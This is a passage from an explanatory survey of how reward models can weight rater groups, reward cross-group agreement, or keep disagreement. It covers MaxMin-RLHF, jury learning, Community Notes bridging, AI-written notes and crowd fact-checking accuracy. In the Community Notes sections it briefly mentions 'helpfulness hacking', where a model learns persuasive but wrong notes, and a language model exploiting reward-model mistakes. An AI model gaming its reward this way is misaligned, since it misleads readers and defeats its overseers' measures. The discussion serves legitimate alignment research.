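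Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries and analysed 16 of the juries. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times the share in the dataset, and the juries reversed the standard classifier's verdict on about 14% of comments. The original raters had disagreed more about these comments than about the rest. Many moderators gave extra seats to the groups that the comments targeted. This approach could address the earlier objection about the lone rater who recognises a coded insult. A developer could give half the seats to members of her religious group whenever a response mentions that religion.

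That would work only if the model could predict that she would recognise the phrase. If she had never rated anything like it, the model would have to predict her vote from her other ratings and those of similar people, and would probably miss what she knew. The predicted votes also all come from one model, so if it misreads a joke, it may misread it for all 12 jurors, and drawing 100 juries won't reveal the mistake. A unanimous predicted jury is therefore much weaker evidence about a fact than agreement among 12 people who have read the comment.

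Jury learning is better suited to showing how a decision depends on who makes it. The system can search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict, so the developer can see whether the decision depends on a single juror. But it doesn't determine who should be on the jury. Gordon and colleagues warn that a developer could pick racist jurors and get a racist classifier, or blame the jury for the developer's own decision. They recommend publishing the jury's composition. Even then, the jurors haven't consented to these particular verdicts and may never have seen the comments, so the jury seems a poor fit for what Coyne calls authority.

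### Equal people, equal groups or the worst-off group

Suppose a population consists of a majority group with 80% of the people and a minority with 20%. On average, the groups score three possible responses as follows:

| Response | Majority's score | Minority's score | Average per person | Average per group | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 2 | **7.6** | 5.5 | 2 |
| Y | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | **6.5** | 5 |
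| Z | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | **6** |

Weighting the groups by population selects X, weighting them equally selects Y, and considering only the less satisfied group selects Z. None of these results is a mistake, because each rule measures something different.

If the target is the population's view, only weighting each group by its share of the population gives the right answer. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the population, and 90% of its members find a joke offensive, as do 40% of everyone else. Then 41% of the population finds it offensive. Giving the two groups equal weight would wrongly put the figure at 65%.

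For a question of fact, the best weights depend on how accurate each group's members are and how far they repeat one another's errors, not on the group's share of the population. In the earlier example with correlated errors, giving the groups equal weight is close to the most precise choice, and it would remain so if the second group were 2% of the population. Weighting by population would then lose most of the benefit of including the second group.

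How to weight groups on a panel with authority is a political choice. The US House of Representatives gives states seats roughly by population, while the Senate gives each state two, and Americans have argued about the difference since 1787. Coyne thinks weighting by group membership can be justified either when raters provide evidence or when they have authority. If raters only extend the designers' judgement, weighting them this way is probably unjustified.

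### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary reward-model training uses the first of these rules, except that it weights groups by their share of the data rather than of the population. Groups can also be taken into account later, when the language model is trained to maximise its reward. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine several preferences with less compute, describes two common approaches. One gives each preference a fixed weight, with the weights adding up to one, and the other maximises the lowest reward.

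Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, introduced the second approach to language models. Their method first sorts raters into groups by how they rate, with no need for demographics. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on its own raters, and repeats until the groups settle. It then trains the language model to maximise

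min(R₁, R₂, …, R_K) − βD,

where R_u is the average reward from group u's reward model, D measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and β sets the penalty for moving. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and improves the language model for that group. The average covers all prompts, so the worst-off group can still lose on a particular one. Requiring every group's approval of each response is a different method.

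The researchers tested this using GPT-4 to simulate people's preferences. They first showed that a single reward model can fail a smaller group. When two groups were the same size, the model correctly predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second fell to 42%, which is below chance.

They then trained language models on three pairs of groups and compared each with the original model. When the data contained ten majority raters for each minority rater, the model trained with a single reward won 45% to 46% of comparisons by the minority's standards. The MaxMin model won 56% to 60%, and did slightly better by the majority's standards too. But the MaxMin model seems to have learned from an evenly split pool, and its advantage over a single-reward model trained on an even split was only 2 to 8 points by the minority's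 standards. The test also used just 50 prompts, so chance could produce gaps of that size.

Rewards are hard to compare across groups because the ratings don't determine what counts as zero for each group, so the developer has to decide. Adding ten points to all of one group's scores doesn't change any choice the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, but it can change which group looks worst off. A group can also look badly off just because its members express stronger preferences, or because nothing the model writes would please them.

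### Learning about a small group from everyone

A group's reward model is only as good as the data behind it. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, point out that MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's preferences from that group's ratings alone, so it does badly when the worst-off group is also small. Their alternative assumes that groups care about some of the same traits in different proportions. It represents group u's preferences as

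θ_u = B w_u,

where B describes the traits and w_u is the weight that the group puts on each. All raters help to estimate B, and only the weights are specific to the group. The worst-off group still sets the goal of the training.

In theory, the error in a group's reward model then shrinks with the square root of the whole dataset's size instead of the group's own. If a group supplied 100 of 10,000 comparisons, its error would fall roughly tenfold, provided the groups share the traits.

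The experiments again used artificial groups. In one, the language model completed film reviews. The majority cared only about brevity, while the minority gave brevity a weight of 30% and positive tone 70%. When the minority supplied 1% of the data, its average score was 0.59 with MaxMin-RLHF and 0.69 with SharedRep-RLHF. A model trained on the true preferences scored 0.81. When the minority supplied 20%, its average score was 0.67 with MaxMin-RLHF and 0.73 with SharedRep-RLHF.

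The results for school mathematics problems were mixed. The majority there wanted short answers and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations, though both gave some credit for correctness. The researchers measured how often each model beat the one trained on the true preferences, by the minority's standards:

| Minority's share of the data | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 30% |
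| 5% | 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 11% | 29% |
| 15% | 31% | 25% |
| 20% | 32% | 23% |

The largest gain was about 20 points, but MaxMin-RLHF did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data, probably because borrowing from the majority helps a group that has almost no data and hurts one that has enough. MaxMin-RLHF also did better when the minority supplied 1% of the data than when it supplied 5%, which suggests that much of the variation is noise.

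A more general risk of borrowing is that it can miss a group's most distinctive concerns, which are the least likely to appear in the shared traits. The less data a group has, the more its reward model depends on what other people care about. If only one small community minds how a chatbot refers to the dead, the method may never learn that this matters. Gordon and colleagues raise the same concern about jury learning, where the model fills gaps in one person's record with other people's opinions.

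### Repairing an existing reward model

Many developers use a reward model trained by someone else and can't reweight the original raters. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, examined nine such models and proposed a repair. They first calculated how often each model ranked two responses in the same order as PRISM's participants, then compared the groups with the highest and lowest agreement. Across the models, this gap ranged from 8 to 16 percentage points for religious groups and was never more than 6 for genders. Comparing only the two extremes exaggerates differences when there are many small groups, because agreement rates in small groups vary more by chance.

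For the repair, the researchers had AI models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group would. They picked pairs of answers to which the reward model gave clearly different scores, and retrained it to minimise

(1 − λ) × average of (r₁ − r₂)² + λ × ‖θ − θ₀‖².

The first term penalises any difference between the two answers' scores, r₁ and r₂. The second penalises moving the model's parameters θ away from their original values θ₀. The setting λ determines the balance between them.

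Li and colleagues reduced the average gap in agreement across nine characteristics from 5.9 to 3.4 percentage points in one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in a second. They put the loss in general ability at about 8%. On a test of difficult chat comparisons, the second model's accuracy fell from 84.9% to 73.9%, which is a large loss for narrowing the gap by 2.4 points.

The gap may have narrowed partly because the models lost ability. A reward model that gave every response the same score would have a perfect first term but would be equally useless to everyone. The researchers report that agreement rose for some groups the models had served badly, so lost ability does not explain all of the narrowing, but agreement also fell for some groups the models had served well.

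The method suits questions on which the designers have decided that several views deserve equal standing. It would do harm on questions of fact. If one group's answer is that a vaccine causes autism and another's is that it doesn't, the two should get different scores. An AI model also wrote the answers, based on its idea of what a Muslim or a pensioner would write, so the method may make the reward model treat stereotypes of these groups more fairly than the people in them.

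### Which groups, and who speaks for them

All these methods need a list of groups or a rule for finding them. Demographic categories are easy to explain and official statistics cover them, but few preference datasets record them, partly because of privacy and legal constraints. These categories also miss much of what divides raters. Grouping people by how they rate, as MaxMin-RLHF does, better matches how the DICES raters divided by values. But a few people who click at random or enjoy abusive replies could also form a group, and a method that prioritizes the worst-off group would then favor them.

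As categories get finer, there are soon too few people to fill them. If each of the seven characteristics in the lottery had only four categories, there would be 16,384 combinations, far more than the 1,394 people in the pool. Sana and colleagues therefore set quotas for each characteristic separately. A panel can meet such quotas for women and for Black people without including any Black women. This matters because raters in a combined group can rate differently from the broader groups they belong to, as they did in DICES.

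When a small group has only one member on the panel, a large weight makes that person's opinion count as the group's. If only one Black rater had judged the DICES conversation about a lynching tree, there would have been a 30% chance that the rater did not share the view of most Black raters, and a weight of five would have multiplied the error by five. Developers can cap the weights, which reduces the noise but leaves the group underrepresented. Gordon and colleagues instead block a jury if the dataset has too few people of the requested kind, and they show where each juror falls within the range of their group. Developers can learn more about what the group thinks only by recruiting more of its members.

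## How can a reward model be trained on cross-group agreement itself?

A developer can train a reward model on agreement by choosing training data on which raters agree, or by building agreement between groups into the score. Reweighting raters changes whose approval counts, but the model still learns to predict a response's total approval.

### Keeping the comparisons on which raters agree

Some of the datasets described earlier leave out comparisons that divided the raters. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested how this affects a reward model. They used comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and several people had judged each comparison. From these they built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with the same spread of agreement as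 the original data, and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons.

The model trained on the full spread was the most accurate, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. The researchers then used the reward models to train a small language model to write summaries, and the full spread again gave the best results. Training with the high-agreement reward model did not improve the summaries on two of three measures of overlap with human-written summaries.

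Gooding and Mansoor argue that raters agree most when one response is obviously worse. In one pair, all 22 raters rejected a summary that garbled the writer's problem. In another, 22 raters split evenly between two competent summaries. A reward model trained only on pairs like the first learns to spot gross faults, but a developer also needs it to tell a good response from a slightly better one.

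The reward models also seemed to learn different aspects of quality. The high-agreement model's scores correlated more strongly with experts' ratings of factual consistency than the full-spread model's did (rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.35), but less strongly with their ratings of relevance (0.51 and 0.74). Much of this could be chance, because the model trained on the random sample reached 0.69 on consistency even though that sample had nearly the same range of agreement as the full spread.

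Instead of discarding comparisons, a developer can push the scores further apart where raters agree. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, did this by adding a margin m to the usual loss:

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m), where m = |k − n/2| / (n/2).

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the curve in the Bradley–Terry formula, and k is the number of votes out of n for one of the responses. The margin is 1 if ten votes are unanimous, 0.4 if they split seven to three, and 0 if they split evenly. When the gap between the scores is 1, the loss on a unanimous pair is 0.69, compared with 0.31 without the margin, so training keeps widening the gap.

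Collecting ten human votes for each pair would have cost too much, so the researchers asked the AI model Llama-3 70B ten times instead. They tested the result on 150 pairs for which three people had estimated how ten people would vote. On prompts with several good answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On prompts with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. The gain is small and comes from a small test, and ten answers from one AI model mainly show how consistent that model is.

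Both methods also ignore who agrees. Ten raters from the same town count for as much as ten raters from ten countries.

### The average, the minimum and the product

A rule that rewards agreement between groups needs to know what each group thinks of a response on its own, because a forced choice doesn't show whether a group finds the losing response acceptable. Suppose two equally large groups approve of two responses as follows:

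| Response | First group | Second group | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | **65%** | 40% | 0.36 |
| B | 65% | 60% | 62.5% | **60%** | **0.39** |

A has the higher average, while B has the higher minimum and the higher product. The product is the chance that two people, one drawn at random from each group, would both approve.

The minimum and the product can also rank responses differently. If 45% of the second group approved of A, its product would be 0.405 and it would rank above B, because the first group's high approval partly makes up for the second group's lower approval. A would still rank below B under the minimum.

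A developer could train a model to predict each group's approval of any response, then use one of these rules to combine the predictions into one reward. The choice of rule determines how much reward the language model gains by changing its answers. Starting from A, winning over another 1% of the first group adds half a point to the average, nothing to the minimum and 0.4 points to the product (counting 0.36 as 36 points). Winning over another 1% of the second group adds half a point to the average, a full point to the minimum and 0.9 points to the product. Applying the minimum to each response is also stricter than MaxMin-RLHF, which uses each group's average over all prompts.

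The minimum becomes unreliable when there are many groups. Suppose 60% of every group approves of a response, and a developer samples ten people from each. With two groups, there is a 30% chance that at least one sample shows approval of 40% or less. With 12 groups, the chance is 89%. The response would then look as divisive as A, even though every group approves of it at the same rate.

Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, faced this problem in 2024 while looking for statements that both Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could support. They ranked statements by their lowest approval in any group. The groups were defined by age, gender and religiosity as well as by side, so a low estimate for one subgroup could exclude a statement that bridged the main divide. The estimate might also be wrong, since an algorithm had filled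 in most of the votes. They therefore also kept statements that did well on a second measure, taken from the social media platform X. In the final vote, at least 84% of participants on every side supported each of the resulting statements, though peacebuilders may be unusually ready to agree.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

X's measure doesn't require a list of groups. It comes from Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context to them, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. This kind of scoring is called *bridging*.

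A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, describe the core of the algorithm, which predicts how rater u will rate note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n.

- μ is the general level of ratings.
- i_u, the rater's intercept, is how generous this rater tends to be.
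- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a line of disagreement. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides.
- i_n, the note's intercept, is the approval that viewpoint and generosity do not explain. X uses it as the note's helpfulness score.

The algorithm has no information about anyone's politics. It adjusts all these numbers until the predictions are close to the actual ratings, and raters who like the same notes end up near each other on the line. On X, the line closely matches left–right politics.

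The algorithm also penalises large values, more heavily for intercepts than for positions. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), who refitted the model to X's public data in *Two Fault Lines*, give the weights as 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for positions. Suppose only raters at position +1 have seen a note, and they like it more than usual. Either the note's intercept or its position could explain this. The explanation with the smallest penalty assigns one sixth of the extra approval to the intercept and five sixths to the position, so a note that only one side has rated gets little credit.

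We can apply the model to responses A and B. Put the first group at +1 and the second at −1, and for simplicity leave out μ, the raters' intercepts and the penalties. For A, i_n + f_n must equal 0.9 and i_n − f_n must equal 0.4, so i_n is 0.65 and f_n is 0.25. For B, i_n is 0.625 and f_n is 0.025. All three earlier rules then have a simple form:

average = i_n, minimum = i_n − |f_n|, product = i_n² − f_n².

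When the two sides are equally far from zero, the intercept is the average of their approval rates, and it is higher for A. It improves on a raw average when one side supplies most of the ratings. If 80% of the raters came from the first group, A's raw approval would be 80%, but its intercept would still be 0.65. The intercept corrects for this imbalance much as post-stratification does, but without demographic data. It does not itself penalise disagreement between the sides.

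Division matters on X because a note must pass a threshold. If the threshold in this example were 0.7, a note that everybody on one side liked would still need approval from 40% of the other side. X also limits how far from zero a published note's position may be. Konya and colleagues likewise favoured statements with a high intercept and a position close to zero.

### Community feedback as a reward

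Li and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose using the intercept to train language models that write notes, a method they call *reinforcement learning from community feedback*. A reward model would first learn to predict how different types of rater would rate a new note. The system would calculate the note's expected intercept from these predictions, and the language model would train to maximize it. Human raters would still decide which notes X publishes.

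A reward has no threshold, however, so raising approval of A from 90% to 100% in the first group would increase the reward as much as raising it from 40% to 50% in the second. A developer who wants agreement would also have to subtract a penalty based on |f_n|. The reward would also depend on simulated raters. If the reward model misjudged what right-leaning people find helpful, the language model could learn to exploit the mistake, and right-leaning people would have no chance to object until X published the ratings of real notes.

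The researchers warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that are persuasive but wrong. People may agree on a note that X publishes even if it is inaccurate.

At least one group has since trained a model on this kind of feedback. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes X's own AI note writer, which drafts notes with two language models. One is the general-purpose Grok 4.20, and the other is CN Grok, a version of Grok trained further on Community Notes data. That training used information about which notes people had found helpful, but the paper doesn't give the algorithm or the reward, which may have been the intercept, publication or something else.

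The system also contains two models that work like reward models. One is a small model trained on the preset tags that raters attach to their ratings and on records of which notes X published. It scores up to three drafts from each writer, and the system keeps the best. The other, a customised Grok, then predicts whether X would publish the note, and the system drops weak candidates. The system uses these scores to select finished notes, but a developer could use similar scores as a reward.

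In June 2026 this system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X published, while using 22% of volunteers' ratings. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) also finds that AI notes took 304 ratings for each successful correction, compared with 908 for human notes. It is unclear how much of these results comes from training on community feedback, because X's system also picks posts that are likely to get a published note and saves ratings by deleting notes whose first ratings are poor. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they make only limited comparisons between ways of writing notes.

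*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for a different method. Its community feedback consists of citations to scientific papers, and a model learns to predict which of two papers will be better received. This rewards popularity, whether or not the people citing a paper usually disagree with one another.

### How real raters judged AI-written notes

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested whether an AI writer can win approval from both sides without such training. Their system used one language model to search for evidence and another to write the notes. They instructed it to use sources from across the political spectrum but did not train either model on ratings. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the system published 1,614 notes on X. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from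 42,521 raters.

Raters preferred the AI notes on average, but the advantage nearly disappeared among right-leaning raters. The ratings below come from a statistical model that allows for differences between individual notes and raters:

| Raters | Human notes | AI notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Neutral | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Right-leaning | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.01 |

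Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes can achieve broad acceptance across the political spectrum, and no group rated them lower than human notes. But the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning raters grew from about 3 points for human notes to 11 for AI notes. The AI notes gained about 7 points over human notes when averaged across the three groups, but only 1 point under the minimum rule.

The choice of sources may partly explain this. The AI notes cited Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes far more often than human notes did, while human notes more often cited posts on X. Right-leaning raters may trust mainstream news less, though the study did not test this.

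X published 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. The lower figure probably understates how well raters received the AI notes. X showed posts to the AI writer only after enough users had flagged them, so AI notes often arrived late and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. The algorithm pulls the intercepts of notes with few ratings towards zero.

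To make a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes had a higher average intercept, 0.21 against 0.18. They would also have passed the publication threshold slightly more often, but that difference could easily be due to chance. When the same person had rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time. The AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of the remaining comparisons, a real but modest advantage.

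Feedback can also improve a note without further training of the language model. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied collaborative notes, which X introduced in February 2026. An AI model drafts a note, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and the model writes a new version. The study covers 211,850 pieces of feedback and 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts.

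On average, the last version of a note had a higher intercept than the first, and notes with more revisions improved more. Gains were larger when suggestions challenged the draft's main claim and smaller when they came from people with extreme political positions. This fits the idea that feedback from partisans does less to make a note acceptable to both sides.

Some of the improvement may not be real, though. X revises notes more readily when raters have judged them unhelpful, and the lowest-scoring notes improved the most. De and colleagues point out that weak notes have more room to improve, but a note that scored low by chance would also tend to score higher the next time. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second, so some of the change in scores may come from the change in raters.

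Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of notes written by humans alone. De and colleagues consider a shortage of raters a main cause. Collaborative notes had a median of five raters across all their versions, while human notes had 23. If each new version needs fresh approval from both sides, the people whose feedback improved a note are no longer available to confirm the improvement.

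### A second line of disagreement

The Community Notes model places everyone on one line, so it cannot represent disagreement that doesn't fall along that line. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line is enough by refitting the core model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters. Their version gives each rater and note two positions.

Adding a second position improved predictions of ratings that the model had not trained on, but adding a third made almost no difference. In a test on a smaller, later release of the data, the typical prediction error was 0.377 with no positions, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three.

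The first line again looks like left–right politics. Notes about COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on the second line. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news. To check that a second line did more than separate topics, they learned raters' positions without using any notes on COVID or Ukraine. Those positions still helped predict how people rated notes on both subjects.

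They then looked at the 20% of notes that divided left and right least, keeping only those with at least 100 ratings. X had published 71.5% of the notes closest to the middle of the second line but only 11.7% of those furthest from it. Notes that bridge the political divide therefore often go unpublished if they split people on the second line.

Andreou and Sirivianos caution that the gap does not arise merely because X uses one line, since the unpublished notes have low intercepts in the two-line model as well. Adding a second line but keeping the current publication rule would not get these notes published. Some of them may also be less helpful. But the one-line model loses the information that people at one end of the second line support these notes.

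A one-line model can miss a disagreement that is unrelated to politics. Suppose half the people on the left and half on the right trust institutions, and a note wins approval from everyone who trusts them and 20% of those who don't. Its approval is then 60% on both the left and the right, so the model can't distinguish it from a note that a random 60% of people like. Under the minimum rule, this note would do as well as response B if a developer defined groups by politics, but its minimum would be 20% if the developer defined them by trust.

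It isn't obvious whether a developer should require agreement on both lines, which would be stricter than X's present rule, or on either, which would be more lenient. Andreou and Sirivianos leave the choice open. They also call "trust in institutions" their own interpretation, because they inferred it from the topics and didn't measure anyone's trust directly. Part of the second line may reflect region or language. The positions learned without the COVID and Ukraine topics show that some second viewpoint carries over between topics, but they matched the second line in the main analysis only weakly.

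The most active 10% of raters supplied 61.5% of the ratings, so a reward model trained on this data would learn what counts as a disagreement mostly from them.

### Does rewarding agreement make answers bland?

Li and colleagues expect that a language model trained only to raise its predicted intercept would settle on a safe, bland style. The earlier example shows how this could happen. If 63% of each group approved of a vague third response, C, it would score below A on the average but above both A and B on the minimum and the product. A language model trained on either of those two scores would learn to write like C, although 90% of the first group approve of A.

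Training data can have the same effect if it overrepresents easy subjects. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, X had published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud but only 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza. Although volunteers had written more notes about Israel and Gaza, a model trained to imitate published notes would have more than three times as many examples about scams.

Blandness is less of a danger if raters can penalize it. Community Notes asks raters whether a note is helpful, and they can mark it as missing the key points or as unnecessary. Li and Bakker's AI notes were neutral but still had substance. They were longer than human notes and cited more sources, and raters called them argumentative less often. But the system that wrote them had not been trained on ratings, so they aren't evidence of what happens when a model is trained for agreement over many rounds. Li and colleagues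 suggest also rewarding notes for a new style or framing. This would keep notes varied, but a novel note can be worse than a familiar one.

### Keeping the disagreement

If people want different answers, a developer may not want to reward agreement at all. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose training several reward models whose disagreements match those of the raters. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B. Reward models with 70% of the total weight should then prefer A, and those with the remaining 30% should prefer B. Such a set is *pairwise calibrated* if this holds for every pair of responses. The error on a set of pairs is

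average of (weighted share of reward models preferring A − share of raters preferring A)².

A standard reward model can also learn that 70% of people prefer A. But it gives A the higher score, so a language model trained on it learns to favour A for everyone. Under the new measure, a single reward model that ranks A higher has an error of (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, on this pair.

The researchers build the set one reward model at a time. They train the first on the shares of votes and each later one mainly to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and they readjust all the weights after each addition. They prove that a small set can come close to perfect calibration, although finding a perfectly calibrated one is computationally intractable in general. They also prove that a developer can remove reward models with extreme views with only a limited loss of accuracy. In tests on four datasets, two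 to four reward models matched the vote shares better than any single ranking of the responses could, and the benefit levelled off at about six.

The developer then trains a separate language model with each reward model. The developer can show users several answers, let them choose the language model they prefer, or pick a language model at random according to its weight. For a poem or a dinner suggestion, this keeps options that the minimum rule would eliminate. In the earlier example, some users would get A and others B.

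The method does not record which rater cast which vote, so it cannot recover which preferences occur together in the same person. If half the raters prefer a formal answer to one prompt and half prefer a formal answer to another, the vote shares are the same whether those are the same people or entirely different people. A reward model in the set may therefore represent a combination of preferences that no actual person holds. Community Notes keeps a pseudonymous record of each rater's votes, so its algorithm can identify which raters usually disagree with each other.

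Halpern and colleagues accept that matching the population is not always appropriate, and that a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer on highly contested subjects. The method is also a poor fit for questions of fact. If 30% of raters wrongly believe that two medicines are safe to take together, a perfectly calibrated set gives their mistake a 30% weight. A chatbot that chose among the resulting language models at random could then give the dangerous answer to three users in ten.

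## Where answers can be checked, is cross-group agreement more often right?

Most of the direct evidence comes from fact-checking, where researchers can compare a crowd's verdict with experts' verdicts. Crowds tend to do better than individuals regardless of who is in them, so measuring what the mixture adds requires comparing a mixed crowd with a uniform crowd of the same size. Few studies do this. In the clearest test, politically mixed crowds judged news about as accurately as crowds of the same size drawn only from the more accurate party.

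### Mixed crowds and uniform crowds

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, used 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article, and 1,128 Americans hired through Mechanical Turk each rated the accuracy of 20 after reading only the headline and opening lines. Half of these raters also saw who had published each article.

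All three fact-checkers put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49% of the time, and the average correlation between their accuracy ratings was 0.62. The researchers used that correlation as a benchmark for politically balanced crowds. Among people who saw the publisher, the average rating of a crowd of eight had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly below the benchmark. A crowd of 22 reached 0.66, which was significantly above it.

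This comparison is biased in the crowd's favor, because the average of three fact-checkers is less noisy than any one of them. If the fact-checkers' ratings vary equally and the crowd correlates equally with each, a correlation of 0.66 with their average corresponds to 0.66 × √((1 + 2 × 0.62)/3), or 0.57, with a single fact-checker. That is slightly lower than the 0.62 correlation between two fact-checkers, but still impressive for people who spent about 36 seconds on each article.

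Allen and colleagues then varied the political makeup of 26-person crowds. Crowds of Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers significantly more than crowds of Republicans did. But Democratic crowds did not differ significantly from balanced ones, either in their correlation with the fact-checkers or in how well they separated true articles from the rest.

A balanced crowd can be nearly as accurate as the better group because the two groups' errors partly cancel. As an invented example, suppose the average rating of a Democratic crowd has a correlation of 0.68 with the fact-checkers, a Republican crowd's has 0.56, and the two crowds have a correlation of 0.75 with each other. If the two crowds' ratings vary equally, their average has a correlation of (0.68 + 0.56)/√(2 + 2 × 0.75), or 0.66, with the fact-checkers, which is higher than the midpoint of 0.62. Mixing can therefore help a developer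 who doesn't know which group is more accurate. In this example, it lowers the correlation by about 0.02 if the developer would have picked the better group, and raises it by about 0.10 if they would have picked the worse one.

A developer who can identify accurate raters may do better by selecting them. Allen and colleagues found that restricting the crowd to Democrats, to people who knew more about politics or to those who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking roughly halved the number of raters needed to reach the 0.62 benchmark. Crowds that mixed intuitive and analytical thinkers did no better than crowds of analytical thinkers.

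The fact-checkers may also share some of the Democrats' assumptions, in which case the Democrats' advantage would partly reflect political similarity. Political similarity is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, since Republicans also agreed less with the fact-checkers about non-political articles. The study tests a crowd's average rating. The most direct test of cross-group agreement would compare articles with the same average rating, to see whether those on which Democrats and Republicans agreed were more often true than those on which they split. The study doesn't report that comparison.

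Wikipedia provides evidence about people who work together. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) studied about 230,000 English-language articles on politics, social issues and science. They scored each editor from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative) by how much text the editor had contributed to articles on American liberalism and American conservatism. They used the variance of these scores to measure how politically mixed each article's editors were. Articles with more mixed editors had higher quality grades, even after the researchers controlled for the number of editors, the number of edits, article length and editor experience.

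For political articles, one extra unit of variance in a team's scores multiplied the odds of a higher grade by almost 19, compared with about 2 for social issues and for science. One unit is the whole possible range, from a team whose members all have the same score to a team split evenly between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04, and an increase of that size would multiply the odds by 19^0.04, or about 1.12.

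The grades also measure quality rather than accuracy, so an article could earn a high grade and still contain mistakes. An algorithm assigned the grades from the articles' content alone, and it matches human editors' grades 63% of the time. Editors also choose what to work on, so Shi and colleagues could not rule out that the people who join mixed teams are simply different from those who don't.

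The mixed teams had longer debates on the articles' discussion pages and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules, such as the one requiring a neutral point of view. If mixing the teams did improve the articles, these debates may be the reason. In that case, people who rate separately, without discussion, would miss much of the benefit, as the simulated jurors in the earlier chapter would have if they had voted before speaking.

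### How often do people agree on something false?

X publishes a Community Note only when people who usually disagree find it helpful, so experts can measure how often such agreement is wrong by checking published notes. In 2024, a team led by the University of California San Diego did this for notes about COVID-19 vaccines and reported the results in the medical journal *JAMA*. According to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, the team drew a random sample of 205 notes from the year after the tool's launch in December 2022, and its reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist. ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024) reports that the reviewers judged 97% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partially accurate and 0.5% (one note) inaccurate. About 93% of the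 notes cited sources of high or moderate credibility.

*Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) cites this audit as evidence that notes rated helpful tend to be accurate, at least in some domains. The audit is good evidence that bridging rarely let through false notes about vaccines, but it doesn't show how much bridging improved accuracy, because that depends on how accurate the proposed notes were. If 90% of proposed vaccine notes were accurate, the odds of accuracy rose from 9 to 1 among proposed notes to about 32 to 1 among published ones, a likelihood ratio of 3.6. If 97% were accurate, published notes were no more accurate than proposed ones.

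The audit also doesn't compare cross-group agreement with agreement within a uniform crowd. A simple majority of all raters, or of raters from one political side, might have chosen equally accurate notes. To isolate the value of cross-group agreement, researchers would need to have experts check a random sample of all proposed notes, then compare the accuracy of the notes X published with that of the notes an equally large panel of raters from one political side would have chosen.

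### Accurate notes that fail to win agreement

A system can avoid publishing false notes by publishing very few notes. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025) found in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* that raters had reached a verdict, either helpful or unhelpful, on only 11.5% of about 1.8 million notes. Some of the other 88.5% were probably poor, and others never got the five ratings they needed to be considered, so leaving a note without a verdict was not always a mistake.

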